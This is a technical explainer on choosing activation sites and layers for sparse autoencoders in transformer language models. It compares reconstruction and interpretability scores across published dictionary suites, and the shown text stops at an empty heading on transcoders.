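# Where to train sparse autoencoders in a transformer: residual stream, MLP outputs, attention outputs and the choice of layers

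## What is a sparse autoencoder, and where in a transformer can one be trained?

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that reconstructs a vector from inside a larger model. It has many thousands of units, but only a few are active for any given vector. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the study of how trained networks produce their outputs, use SAEs mainly on large language models. The vectors inside these models contain hundreds or thousands of numbers that mean little individually. An SAE's units often respond to something recognizable. For example, one may become active on text in Arabic script and another on apostrophes.

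A language model computes these vectors for every piece of text, at every layer and at several points within each layer. An SAE is usually trained on the vectors from just one of those points, called its *activation site*, and can only represent what passes through it.

### Inside a transformer block

Almost all current large language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), looks up a starting vector for each, and passes these vectors through a stack of layers, also called blocks. For each token, the model keeps one running vector, called the *residual stream*. Each layer adds the result of its computation to this vector instead of overwriting it.

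The first of a layer's two components is attention, which consists of several *heads* working in parallel. For each position, a head computes a weight for every position it can draw on (in a model that generates text from left to right, the current position and those before it) and takes the weighted average of vectors derived from those positions. Information moves between tokens only in this step. The model then concatenates the heads' results into one vector, $z_{cat}$, and multiplies it by a matrix $W_O$ to get the attention output, $a_l$ for layer $l$.

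The second component, the multilayer perceptron (MLP), processes each position separately. In its simplest form, it multiplies its input by one matrix, applies a nonlinear function to get its hidden neurons' activations, $n_l$, and multiplies those by a second matrix to get the MLP output, $m_l$.

*MoRFI* (2026) sets out the update in the order in which it happens. With $h_{l-1}$ for the residual stream as it enters layer $l$, and $r_l$ for its state halfway through:

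$$r_l = h_{l-1} + a_l$$

$$h_l = r_l + m_l = h_{l-1} + a_l + m_l$$

Both components work from a rescaled copy of the stream, but they add to the stream itself. Apply the update layer after layer and the stream turns out to be a plain sum, the starting vector plus every attention output and every MLP output so far:

$$h_l = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{l} (a_k + m_k)$$

The residual stream is a running total of what the model's components have written to it. *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes it as encoding everything the model has computed about the current token up to that layer, which is a slight overstatement. The attention weights a head computes are not themselves added to the stream, and a later layer can add a vector that cancels an earlier one. Most of what follows depends on the difference between running totals like this one and vectors that belong to a single component.

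### How a sparse autoencoder works

Interpreting a language model one neuron at a time mostly fails. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) studied a small language model in which a single neuron responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Such a neuron is called *polysemantic*, and the usual suspected cause is *superposition*. A network that needs to represent more properties, or *features*, than it has dimensions can give each feature its own direction and let the directions overlap. The case for reading single coordinates is even weaker in the residual stream, where *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023) found them no more interpretable than random directions.

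An SAE looks for the overlapping directions. Call the activation vector $x$, with $n$ entries. The *encoder* turns it into a much longer list of activities $f(x)$, with $M$ entries, most of them zero:

$$f(x) = \sigma(W_{enc}\,x + b_{enc})$$

The *decoder* then rebuilds the vector as a weighted sum:

$$\hat{x} = W_{dec}\,f(x) + b_{dec} = b_{dec} + \sum_{i=1}^{M} f_i(x)\,d_i$$

Each of the $M$ units is called a *latent*. It has a row in the encoder, used to compute its activation, and a direction $d_i$, a column of $W_{dec}$, which it adds to the reconstruction when active. An SAE is also called a *dictionary* because of this set of directions. Earlier papers also call latents "features", which blurs the distinction between a unit of the SAE and something the model represents. *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) uses an existing SAE for layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B, which has 65,536 latents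 for vectors of 4,096 numbers.

Training minimises a loss with two parts, the squared reconstruction error and a charge for activity:

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda\, S(f(x))$$

The function $\sigma$ and the charge $S$ together make up the sparsity rule, and the field has used several:

- ReLU with an L1 penalty. ReLU sets negative values to zero, and $S$ is the sum of the activities. This was the rule in 2023. Cunningham and colleagues had to fix the length of the dictionary directions, because otherwise the network could dodge the penalty by shrinking the activities and lengthening the directions.
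- TopK. The encoder keeps the $K$ largest values and sets the rest to zero, so the number of active latents needs no penalty.
- JumpReLU with an L0 penalty. Each latent has a learned threshold. Values above it pass unchanged, values below it become zero, and $S$ is simply the count of active latents. The count can differ from token to token. A count has no useful gradient, so training relies on an estimate of one.

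*Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024) used JumpReLU for its large open set of SAEs on Google's Gemma 2 models. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) kept JumpReLU for Gemma 3, with a penalty on the squared difference between the number of active features and a chosen target.

The loss does not reward readability, but it does reward sparsity, and there is an argument that this pushes the autoencoder towards the model's own features. Most properties of text are absent most of the time. Very few tokens are Arabic, for example, or part of a DNA sequence. If a model represents thousands of such properties in a space of fewer dimensions, their activities generally can't be recovered from the vector, because there are more unknowns than equations. Recovery becomes possible when only a handful are present at once, a result that Bricken and colleagues take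 from the mathematics of compressed sensing. If the vectors are sums of a few features, the description with the fewest active units is the one whose directions match those features, since a dictionary of mixed-up directions would need several units to express a single feature.

That is a hypothesis about the model, and it needs to be checked on individual latents. Bricken and colleagues checked the Arabic-script latent in some detail. Arabic script makes up 0.13% of their training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the latent is active, rising to 98% where its activity is high. Removing the latent made the model worse at predicting Arabic text. Since the autoencoder was trained only on activation vectors and never on the model's predictions, this second result is good evidence that the model uses the direction and that it is more than a pattern in the data.

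However, a dictionary's latents depend partly on the settings used to train it. If two features often occur together, using a single latent for the pair reduces the number of active latents, and Lieberum and colleagues think it plausible that wide dictionaries use some of their extra latents for such combinations. Cunningham and colleagues varied the sparsity penalty and found a smooth trade-off between sparsity and accuracy, with no kink to mark a natural choice of penalty. They read this as some evidence that there is no single correct way to break the vectors up.

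### The sites

Six places in a block supply vectors for a dictionary.

| Site | Symbol | What the vector holds |
|---|---|---|
| Residual stream after the MLP | $h_l$ | Running total: everything written up to the end of layer $l$ |
| Residual stream between attention and MLP | $r_l$ | Running total: everything written so far, without layer $l$'s MLP output |
| MLP hidden neurons | $n_l$ | One component's inner working, before it adds anything |
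| MLP output | $m_l$ | One component's addition |
| Joined head outputs | $z_{cat}$ | One attention layer's inner working, with each head in its own stretch of the vector |
| Attention output | $a_l$ | One component's addition, with all heads summed |

The vectors in the last two rows differ only by multiplication by $W_O$, which cannot add information but does mix the heads. In the joined vector, a researcher can still tell which numbers came from which head. The main reason to train there is that this makes it possible to calculate how much each head contributes to a latent's activity.

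The term "attention SAE" refers to different activations in different published suites. Lieberum and colleagues train theirs on the joined head outputs, before $W_O$. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, train theirs on the attention output of Alibaba's Qwen3 models, after $W_O$. "MLP output" can also be ambiguous, because Gemma 2 rescales the MLP's result before adding it to the residual stream. Lieberum and colleagues collect the result after the rescaling, so their MLP output is the vector that is added to the stream.

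SAEs are rarely trained on the midpoint $r_l$. Lieberum and colleagues mention one release that covers it, OpenAI's set of TopK SAEs for every layer and sublayer of GPT-2 small, a model from 2019. Their own suite covers three sites per layer: the joined head outputs, the MLP output, and the residual stream after the MLP. They cover two Gemma 2 models in full, one with 26 layers and therefore $26 \times 3 = 78$ sites, and one with 42 layers and 126 sites. They trained SAEs of more than one width at each site, so the main release has over 400. Counting the different levels of sparsity, they published more than 2,000.

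McDougall and colleagues also trained sparse autoencoders at all three sites in every layer of Gemma 3. *Qwen-Scope* (Qwen Team, 2026) used only the residual stream, at every layer of seven models. This meant 28 places in the 28-layer Qwen3-1.7B, whereas He and colleagues covered 84 in the instruction-tuned version of the same model.

Lieberum and colleagues report that raw activation sizes also vary over multiple orders of magnitude between layers and sites, so the same penalty $\lambda$ would be strong in one place and negligible in another. They divide the activations at each place by a fixed number that makes their mean squared length one, and undo the scaling after training.

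### Four scores

Papers compare dictionaries with a handful of numbers. *L0* measures sparsity. It is the average number of latents active on a token:

$$L_0 = \mathbb{E}_x \lVert f(x) \rVert_0$$

An L0 of 80 in a dictionary of 16,000 latents means that about one latent in 200 is active at a time.

The *fraction of variance unexplained* (FVU) measures how far the rebuilt vector is from the original, relative to a baseline that always guesses the mean activation $\bar{x}$:

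$$\mathrm{FVU} = \frac{\mathbb{E}\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\lVert x - \bar{x} \rVert^2}$$

A fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) of zero means the reconstruction is perfect, and an FVU of one means it is no better than predicting the mean. Some papers, including the one by He and colleagues, instead report the fraction of variance explained, which is one minus the FVU. When a single direction carries most of the variance, a dictionary can score well by reconstructing that direction and little else. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) therefore reports both the ordinary FVU and a version that excludes the direction of greatest variance.

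FVU takes no account of what the rest of the model does with the error. *Delta loss* does. The experimenter runs the model on text, swaps the activations at one site for their reconstructions, lets the remaining layers finish, and records how much worse the model has become at predicting the next token:

$$\Delta\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{rebuilt}} - \mathcal{L}_{\text{original}}$$

In an early example, Cunningham and colleagues replaced the residual stream at layer 2 of Pythia-70M, a very small open model, with a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction. Perplexity, the exponential of the loss, rose from 25 to 40, which is a large delta loss of about 0.47.

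*Loss recovered* puts the same rise on a scale from the intact model down to one in which the site outputs nothing but zeros:

$$\text{loss recovered} = 1 - \frac{\mathcal{L}_{\text{rebuilt}} - \mathcal{L}_{\text{original}}}{\mathcal{L}_{\text{zeroed}} - \mathcal{L}_{\text{original}}}$$

Suppose a model has a loss of 3.0, setting some site to zero raises it to 3.5, and the reconstruction gives 3.1. The delta loss is 0.1 and the loss recovered is 80%. If zeroing the site had raised the loss to 8.0 instead, the same delta loss would count as 98% recovered. The percentage therefore depends on how much zeroing the site raises the loss, which affects how to interpret claims of high recovery. For example, *Attention SAEs Scale to GPT-2 Small*, an interim report, says that its attention-output dictionaries often recover more than 80% of the loss.

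### How the first studies chose

In the earliest of the relevant studies, *Transformer visualization via dictionary learning*, Yun, Chen and colleagues (2021) learned a single dictionary for the outputs of the different layers of BERT, a 12-layer model from 2018. They reasoned that if each layer's output is the sum of all the modifications before it, the same directions should appear at many depths. They used an iterative algorithm to find a sparse set of non-negative coefficients for each vector, a method known as sparse coding, rather than an encoder network. The shared dictionary let them follow one direction through the model. For example, one direction responded to "left" in all its senses at the bottom layer, but only to "left" as in "departed" by layer 4.

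Bricken and colleagues had no layer to choose, because their transformer had only one. They trained sparse autoencoders with 512 to 131,072 latents on 8 billion activation vectors from its 512 hidden MLP neurons. Anthropic researchers had already analysed a one-layer attention-only model without having to decompose any hidden activations, but adding an MLP made it necessary to decompose the MLP's neurons. Using a single layer also made a latent's effect on the output easy to compute, because that effect is close to linear. They noted that the method could equally apply to the residual stream or to the outputs of attention heads.

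Cunningham and colleagues, whose paper appeared in the same few weeks, worked mainly on the residual streams of Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M, which are 512 and 1,024 numbers wide. They also tried the MLPs, with what they call mixed success. Many of the latents there were *dead*, meaning they never activated on any text. In a dictionary with twice as many latents as the MLP had neurons, fewer than half the latents might be active enough to interpret, except in the early layers. They concluded that their training methods were "best suited to the residual stream".

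That phrase only describes which site the 2023 recipe could handle. Part of the difficulty with MLPs came from the recipe, which forced the encoder and decoder to share one matrix. More latents stayed active on the MLPs when each had its own. The sites also weren't compared on equal terms, because the published interpretability scores for the MLPs come from dictionaries with a different width and sparsity penalty. When SAEs reached commercial models in 2024, the projects on Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4 still used the residual stream, each at a single layer. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) chose a layer near the end of the network for GPT-4.

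## How well are the different sites reconstructed, and can their scores be compared?

Two open suites of sparse autoencoders cover every layer of a language model at all three usual sites, and their creators seem to disagree about which site does best. Lieberum and colleagues, working on Gemma 2, found that replacing the residual stream with its reconstruction consistently harmed the model's performance more than replacing an MLP output or the joined outputs of the attention heads, even though FVU was roughly the same at all three sites. He, Shu and colleagues (2024) trained dictionaries throughout Meta's Llama 3.1 8B for *Llama Scope* and concluded that the residual-stream ones "generally outperform those trained on other positions" on L0, explained variance and delta loss.

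For delta loss, that conclusion does not fit their own plots. For the dictionaries with about 32,000 latents, the plotted results for all 32 layers fall within these approximate ranges:

| Site in Llama 3.1 8B | Explained variance | Delta loss | L0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Residual stream | 0.6 to 0.9 | 0.05 to 2 | 20 to 120 |
| MLP output | 0.5 to 0.9 | 0.02 to 0.2 | 50 to 200 |
| Attention output | 0.6 to 0.9 | 0.001 to 0.01 | 50 to 200 |

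These ranges are the limits of the plots' axes, so they are outer bounds, and they pool ReLU and TopK dictionaries. Still, the gap in delta loss is too large for the axes to explain. At layer 15, a residual-stream dictionary with about 131,000 latents raises the model's loss by 0.162, around sixteen times the top of the attention range. In Llama Scope, as in Gemma Scope, substituting the residual stream therefore raises the loss most.

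The claim may hold for the other two scores. The TopK dictionaries have an L0 of 50 everywhere, so the spread in L0 must come mostly from the ReLU dictionaries. Those seem to have needed fewer active latents on the residual stream. The ranges of explained variance overlap too much to rank the sites.

Lieberum and colleagues plot their middle-layer results for all three sites on one scale, with delta losses between 0.001 and 1 and FVUs between about 0.04 and 0.7. On the residual stream at layer 20 of the 9-billion-parameter model, delta loss ranges from roughly 0.02 to 0.5, depending on the dictionary's width and L0. McDougall and colleagues report the same pattern for Gemma 3, with higher delta loss on the residual stream and comparable FVU. However, the plot they cite shows only residual-stream dictionaries for the 1-billion-parameter model, so the only evidence for the comparison with other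 sites is their statement.

### Why the same FVU does more damage in the residual stream

Lieberum and colleagues attribute their result to the role of the residual stream, through which all information from earlier layers must pass to reach later ones. A single attention or MLP layer typically adds only a small fraction of the stream, so a large error in that layer's output is a small error in the stream.

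The effect is easy to calculate. Let $s$ be the typical distance of a site's vectors from their mean (the root mean square). The typical size of the reconstruction error is then

$$\text{error} = s\sqrt{\mathrm{FVU}}$$

Suppose $s$ is 100 for the residual stream and 10 for an MLP output, and both dictionaries have an FVU of 0.2. The residual-stream error is $100\sqrt{0.2} \approx 45$ and the MLP error is $10\sqrt{0.2} \approx 4.5$. The MLP layer adds its output to the stream, so its error is also 4.5 there. To disturb the model as little, a residual-stream dictionary would need an FVU of $4.5^2/100^2 \approx 0.002$. Even replacing the MLP output with its mean, which gives an FVU of 1, would produce an error of only 10.

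The comparison is also uneven because a residual-stream dictionary has to reconstruct everything the model has written so far, whereas an MLP dictionary leaves the rest of the stream untouched. If dictionaries replaced forty sublayers at once, each with an independent error of 4.5, the combined error would be about $4.5\sqrt{40} \approx 28$. That is much closer to 45, and it excludes any extra error that arises as later layers respond to earlier errors.

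Lieberum and colleagues offer the bottleneck account as a conjecture. In its favour, they note that replacing the residual stream with its mean also hurts the model far more than replacing one layer's output with its mean. A direct test would add errors of equal size at different sites and compare the losses, because an error's effect depends on its direction and how the remaining layers process it, as well as on its size.

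In Llama Scope's residual-stream results, explained variance and delta loss give very different comparisons of layers 7 and 23. Across ReLU and TopK dictionaries of both widths, explained variance is about 0.64 to 0.71 at layer 7 and 0.68 to 0.76 at layer 23, while delta loss rises from about 0.09–0.21 to 0.30–0.54. The layer 23 reconstructions capture at least as large a share of the activations' variance as those at layer 7, but they increase the model's loss by around three times as much.

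He, Shu and colleagues have a different conjecture for why the residual stream might be easier to reconstruct. Under the hypothesis of cross-layer superposition, several layers each contribute a small part of one feature, so a dictionary trained on one layer's output has only a fragment of it to learn from. This could be true alongside the bottleneck account, which concerns what happens to the error afterwards rather than how well a dictionary can fit a site.

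### Differences in how the suites were built

Three differences in method could still affect the comparison between the suites.

For attention, Lieberum and colleagues reconstruct the joined head outputs, before the matrix $W_O$, while He, Shu and colleagues reconstruct the attention layer's output. An error $e$ in the joined vector becomes $W_O e$ after the matrix, which can stretch some directions and shrink others. If it multiplies one direction by 3 and another by 0.1, two errors of equal length, one along each direction, will differ 900-fold in squared length afterwards. They count equally in an FVU measured before $W_O$, so the two suites' attention scores measure different things. Gemma 2 also rescales the attention result after $W_O$, which adds to the difference. Neither suite trains dictionaries on both sides of the matrix in one model, so the size of this effect is unknown. It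 doesn't affect comparisons between the residual stream and the MLP output.

There is better evidence on the **sparsity rule**. In *Jumping Ahead*, Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) trained JumpReLU and TopK dictionaries on Gemma 2 9B at all three sites, after layers 9, 20 and 31. At a given L0, the JumpReLU dictionaries reconstructed the activations at least as well as the TopK ones and often slightly better, with similar results at each site. An advantage this small can't account for a gap of one or two orders of magnitude in delta loss. The two suites differ even less in use, because He, Shu and colleagues convert their TopK dictionaries after training, replacing the fixed count with a threshold that lets 50 latents through on average. On the residual stream, this conversion left explained variance almost unchanged.

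However, Llama Scope fixes the average number of active latents at 50, so it gives only one point per site and width, while Gemma Scope gives a curve over many values of L0. If MLP outputs need more active latents than the residual stream, an average of 50 puts the MLP dictionaries at a disadvantage that might disappear at 100.

Equal L0 also doesn't guarantee that the active latents contribute equally. Lieberum and colleagues estimated how much each active latent contributed to the model's score for the correct next token, then divided the effective number of contributors by the number active, so a value of one would mean equal contributions. The contributions became more even as L0 rose, especially on the residual stream. An L0 of 100 can therefore mean a hundred useful latents at one site, but a few important ones and many that contribute little at another.

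**The definition of explained variance.** Where FVU divides the error by the variance around the mean, He, Shu and colleagues divide it by the squared length of the activation itself:

$$\mathrm{EV} = 1 - \frac{\lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert^2}{\lVert x\rVert^2}$$

This gives a dictionary credit for reconstructing the mean, which its decoder bias can supply without any active latents. Write $V$ for the variance around the mean $\bar{x}$. Averaging the numerator and denominator over tokens gives

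$$\mathrm{EV} = 1 - \mathrm{FVU}\times\frac{V}{V+\lVert\bar{x}\rVert^2}$$

For a given variance and FVU, explained variance on this definition rises with the size of the mean. A site with a variance of 100, a squared mean of 300 and an FVU of 0.4 scores 0.9. A second site with the same variance, a mean of zero and an FVU of 0.2 scores only 0.8, although its dictionary leaves half as much of the variance unexplained. Llama Scope does not report the sites' means, so we can't tell whether this changes their order in Llama 3.1 8B. The formula does imply that an explained variance of 0.70 in Llama Scope corresponds to an FVU of at least 0.30.

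### Loss recovered favours sites that the model can't do without

Loss recovered is a poor way to compare sites, because the cost of removing a site varies so much from one to another.

Neuronpedia's *gemma-2-2b · 12-gemmascope-res-16k*, a data page for one Gemma Scope dictionary on the residual stream, gives a real case. The model's loss is 2.94 normally, 3.05 with the reconstruction and 12.44 with the site ablated. The delta loss is 0.11 and the ablation costs 9.50, so the dictionary recovers

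$$1 - \frac{0.11}{9.50} \approx 99\%$$

The ablated model is a very easy baseline to beat. Guessing evenly among the roughly 256,000 tokens in Gemma 2's vocabulary would give a loss of about 12.45, so the ablation has destroyed practically all of the model's ability to predict text. A single attention or MLP layer usually matters much less to the result.

That difference can reverse the ranking of two dictionaries. Suppose an attention-output dictionary has a delta loss of 0.01 at a site where ablation raises the loss by 0.05. It recovers 80% of the loss, compared with 99% for the residual-stream dictionary, yet it raises the model's loss by less than a tenth as much. The 80% is still informative, because it means the dictionary loses a fifth of what that layer contributes to prediction, but it doesn't measure the effect on the model as a whole.

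The score also depends on which ablation is used as the baseline. Setting a site to zero removes its mean as well as its variation, and later layers may depend on the mean as a constant input. A dictionary with every latent switched off still outputs its decoder bias, which will usually be closer to the mean than to zero. Replacing the site with its mean is therefore a fairer baseline, and will often give a lower percentage.

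### A different order in Qwen3

In the most recent comparison across sites, He, Wang and colleagues evaluated their dictionaries on Qwen3-4B. Those on the residual stream and the attention output explained a high fraction of the variance, while those on MLP outputs in the middle layers did notably worse. But the attention-output dictionaries did worst on delta loss. Results on the smaller Qwen3-1.7B followed the same trend.

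This is hard to reconcile with the bottleneck account, at least as a general rule. An attention output is one small addition to the stream, and a dictionary that captures most of its variance should leave only a small error. Whether the site is before or after $W_O$ doesn't explain the result either. He, Wang and colleagues and Llama Scope both train after the matrix, and in Llama 3.1 8B the attention outputs have the lowest delta loss of the three sites.

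To explain the scores, He, Wang and colleagues suggest that middle MLP layers may hold more complex and entangled features, and that attention layers capture relations between tokens, which are more distributed and so harder to recover. But features that are hard to recover should also lower the variance explained, which is high for attention outputs. A few directions might carry most of the variance in Qwen3's attention outputs, while the model's predictions depend on directions with less variance, which the dictionaries miss. Measuring the variance explained with the largest directions removed would test this.

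### Interpretability ratings by site

A dictionary can reconstruct the activations at its site well with latents that nobody can interpret, so reconstruction scores also need evidence about whether the latents are interpretable. Surprisingly little of that evidence compares sites.

Rajamanoharan and colleagues ran the best-designed human study, which was meant to compare three sparsity rules (JumpReLU, TopK and an earlier gated design). They used 81 dictionaries for Gemma 2 9B, covering these rules, three sites, three layers and three levels of L0, near 20, 75 and 150. Each of five raters looked at one latent from every dictionary, in random order, and answered yes, maybe or no to whether it was mostly monosemantic, meaning that it responded to a single recognisable thing. The three sparsity rules received similar ratings.

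The 405 ratings would support only a fairly weak comparison of sites. With 135 ratings per site, the share of "yes" answers at two sites would have to differ by around 12 percentage points before chance became an unlikely explanation. Each layer at a given site has only 45 ratings.

Rajamanoharan and colleagues also had Google's Gemini Flash write an explanation of each latent and then predict the latent's activity from that explanation. They scored each latent by the correlation between its predicted and real activity. They did this for 1,000 latents from each of 154 dictionaries, enough to detect small differences, and broke the results down by site and layer. However, the breakdown pools dictionaries with very different levels of sparsity, so a difference between two sites may be due to sparsity rather than the sites themselves.

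The two other suites report ratings only for residual-stream latents, so they don't allow a comparison between sites. He, Shu and colleagues had GPT-4o score 768 latents from layers 7, 15 and 23 on a five-point scale, and judged by hand that about 10% of a subset were uninterpretable. McDougall and colleagues found that latents which activate more often tend to be slightly less interpretable. A future comparison between sites would have to allow for this, since a site with more frequently active latents could get lower ratings for that reason alone.

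Ratings of this kind also do not show whether two sites yield the same features. *Rethinking Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoders through the Representation of Polysemous Words* (2025) finds that features differ between components even within one layer.

### Which comparisons are valid

The safest comparison is between dictionaries for the same site and layer of the same model, evaluated on the same text. All the reconstruction scores are then comparable, including loss recovered, because ablating the site raises the model's loss by the same amount for each dictionary. Sparsity still has to be matched, preferably by comparing whole curves of error against L0. Width should be matched too, though dead latents can leave a dictionary with far fewer working units than its nominal width.

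Raw delta loss is the right measure for comparing sites within one model if the goal is to run the model with one site replaced, while mean-centred FVU at matched L0 is better for judging how well a sparse dictionary describes each site's own activity. A report of FVU for the attention site should specify whether it was measured before or after $W_O$. Loss recovered should not be used to rank sites unless the increase in loss from ablating each site is also reported.

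The length of the test passages can also affect how the sites compare. In the middle layer of Gemma 2 9B, Lieberum and colleagues found that the reconstruction error for the joined head outputs rises over roughly the first 100 tokens and then stays flat. The error for the MLP output peaks at around the tenth token and then falls slightly, while the error for the residual stream keeps rising for longer. Short passages could therefore rank the sites differently from passages of 1,024 tokens, the length used for both Gemma Scope and Llama Scope.

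Between suites, one can reasonably compare the order of the sites but not the values. Delta loss depends on the model and the text as well as the dictionary, as He, Shu and colleagues saw when they moved their dictionaries from the base version of Llama 3.1 8B to the instruction-tuned version and tested them on chat histories. The layer-15 dictionary with a delta loss of 0.162 on the base model scored only 0.090 on the tuned one, at the same L0. They attribute the drop to a task that is less sensitive to errors, not to a better fit between the dictionary and the tuned model. Lieberum and colleagues even found cases in which inserting a base-model dictionary into the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 9B improved its predictions of the user's prompts. Tuning trains a model to produce good replies, not to predict what users write, so an imperfect reconstruction can accidentally improve those predictions.

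## What do residual-stream and MLP-output dictionaries each learn?

The residual stream is a running total, so a dictionary trained on it after layer $l$ can have a latent for anything the model has written so far, unless a layer in between has cancelled it. A dictionary trained on the MLP output $m_l$ can only learn what that MLP adds.

Imagine a feature for legal language. The MLP at layer 5 writes it to the stream as a vector of length 4 along a direction $d$. No other layer writes along $d$, and the MLP at layer 9 uses the feature to make words such as "hereinafter" more likely. The dictionaries could then learn these latents:

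| Layer | Residual-stream dictionary | MLP-output dictionary |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | Nothing yet | Nothing |
| 5 | Legal language | Legal language |
| 6 to 8 | Legal language | Nothing |
| 9 | Legal language, and "a legal word comes next" | "A legal word comes next" |

The legal-language feature stays in the residual stream after layer 9 because using a feature does not remove it. The layer-9 MLP output contains only the consequence, in a different direction from $d$. The layer-8 residual-stream dictionary would show a researcher that the model represents legal language at that layer, but not which layer wrote it. To learn that layer 5 wrote it, the researcher would need the MLP-output dictionaries, and would then have to check separately whether the feature was still in the stream at layer 9.

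When several layers each write part of a feature, however, some MLP-output dictionaries can miss it. Suppose the MLPs at layers 3, 4 and 5 write vectors of length 1, 1 and 2 along $d$. The stream after layer 5 still holds a vector of length 4, but each MLP-output dictionary receives only its own layer's vector. If a latent's threshold is 1.5, the dictionaries for layers 3 and 4 will miss the feature.

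However, the sum only determines what a dictionary *could* learn. Only a limited number of latents can be active at once, and a residual-stream dictionary has far more to describe. In the earlier example, the typical distance from the mean was 100 for the stream and 10 for an MLP output. Leaving out a feature of length 4 adds 16 to the squared error wherever the feature is active, which is 16% of the MLP output's variance but only 0.16% of the stream's. Training therefore puts much more pressure on the MLP-output dictionary to learn the feature.

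### A test with ambiguous words

Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues compared sites within one layer using PS-Eval, the test they built for *Rethinking Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoders through the Representation of Polysemous Words*. It has 1,112 pairs of sentences that share a word. The word has the same meaning in both sentences in half the pairs and different meanings in the rest, as with outer "space" and the "space" between someone's teeth. For each sentence, they take the model's activation at the shared word and note which latent is most active. Ideally, the top latent would be the same for both sentences when the word's meaning is the same, and different otherwise.

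*Recall* is the share of same-meaning pairs with the same top latent, and *specificity* is the share of different-meaning pairs with different top latents. The F1 score combines recall with *precision*, the share of pairs with the same top latent that have the same meaning.

Their comparison of sites used layer 4 of GPT-2 small, with 24,576 latents and the same L1 penalty for each dictionary. The residual-stream and MLP-output dictionaries had higher F1 scores than the attention-output dictionary, but the attention-output dictionary had markedly higher specificity. They plot these results without printing the values, and conclude that attention helps to distinguish the meanings of a word.

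High specificity is weak evidence for that. As Minegishi and colleagues point out themselves, a dictionary whose top latent is random would almost never have the same one twice, so its specificity would be close to 100%. They recommend F1 or accuracy instead. But F1 is generous to the opposite failure. A dictionary that always has the same top latent for a given word, whatever it means, has a recall of 100% and a precision of 50%, which gives

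$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times 1 \times 0.5}{1 + 0.5} \approx 0.67$$

An openly available residual-stream dictionary for GPT-2 small scored only slightly higher, at 0.73, with a recall of 0.94 and a specificity of 0.38. Its top latent apparently depends mostly on the word itself. Another openly available residual-stream dictionary, for Gemma 2 2B, scored 0.60, lower than a dictionary that ignored meaning would score.

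The additive update may explain the pattern across sites. The shared word has the same starting vector in both sentences, and that vector is part of the residual stream. An early MLP also responds largely to the current token. An attention output depends more on the surrounding words, so its top latent would change more often between the sentences, including when the word's meaning stays the same. This would produce the higher specificity and lower F1 seen in the plots even if attention outputs don't separate meanings especially well.

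There are other reasons not to rely on this result. The sites' activations differ in scale, so one L1 penalty will not produce equal sparsity at each. The standard ReLU dictionary in these experiments averaged 531 active latents for a vector of only 768 numbers, and PS-Eval uses one of them. The result also doesn't distinguish the residual stream from the MLP output, since both score higher than attention on F1 and lower on specificity.

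### How much do the two dictionaries overlap?

There doesn't seem to be a published figure for the share of latents that a residual-stream dictionary and an MLP-output dictionary at the same layer have in common. It would be easy to calculate. Both decoders consist of directions in the same space, so one could take each MLP-output direction $u_i$, find the most similar residual-stream direction $r_j$, and average the similarities:

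$$\mathrm{MMCS} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\max_j \cos(u_i, r_j)$$

The result would be harder to interpret, because two dictionaries for the *same* site don't fully agree either. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025) compares dictionaries that differ only in their random starting weights. Their overlap falls as the number of latents grows and as more latents are active at a time. MLP dictionaries agreed with each other more than residual-stream ones did in SmolLM and GPT-2, but not in Pythia. A 50% overlap between sites might therefore mean that their contents are very different, or that they are about as similar as two training runs at one site.

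Comparing latents with neurons provides some indirect evidence. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026), a version of the 2024 study of Claude 3 Sonnet, took a random set of residual-stream latents and looked up the best-matching neuron for each in the preceding MLP layers. The latents had almost no resemblance in meaning to their matched neurons, which suggests that the dictionary does more than recover the activity of individual neurons. An MLP-output dictionary might still have found the same latents, since it too can combine many neurons into one direction.

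### The case for each site

The main argument for dictionaries on component outputs is that one knows where each latent comes from. Ge, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs*, trained dictionaries on everything that writes to GPT-2's residual stream: the word embedding, every attention output and every MLP output. They could then write any vector $x$ in the stream as

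$$x = p + \sum_{S}\left(\sum_i f_i^{S} d_i^{S} + \varepsilon^{S}\right)$$

where $p$ is the positional embedding, $S$ runs over the dictionaries upstream, and $\varepsilon^S$ is what dictionary $S$ fails to reconstruct. Each active latent in the sum belongs to a known component. Ge and colleagues call this division crucial for connecting earlier latents to later ones. The cost is that the errors add up as well. After $l$ layers there are $2l + 1$ error terms, against one for a dictionary trained directly on the stream.

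In *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability* (2025), Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose cite earlier work by Balagansky and colleagues to argue that residual-stream dictionaries for nearby layers learn very similar features, "effectively wasting training compute", while those for nearby MLPs learn disjoint sets. This is what one would expect from the imagined legal feature, which takes up a latent in every residual-stream dictionary from layer 5 onwards but in only one MLP-output dictionary.

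Supporters of the residual stream argue that a dictionary should describe what later layers receive. *Analyze Feature Flow to Enhance Interpretation and Steering in Language Models* (2025) describes the residual stream as the main conduit of information in a transformer. When layer 9 uses the legal feature, it responds to the total along $d$, whether that came from one layer or three. A residual-stream dictionary describes that total with one latent. It also includes what attention has brought in from other tokens, which MLP-output dictionaries would leave out. This argument would be strong if, as the Llama Scope team conjectures, several layers often build one feature together.

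I think each argument is right about a different question. The residual stream is the natural place to look for what the model represents at a given point, and a single dictionary may be enough. Finding out which component put that information there requires dictionaries on component outputs, and usually many of them.

### Transcoders

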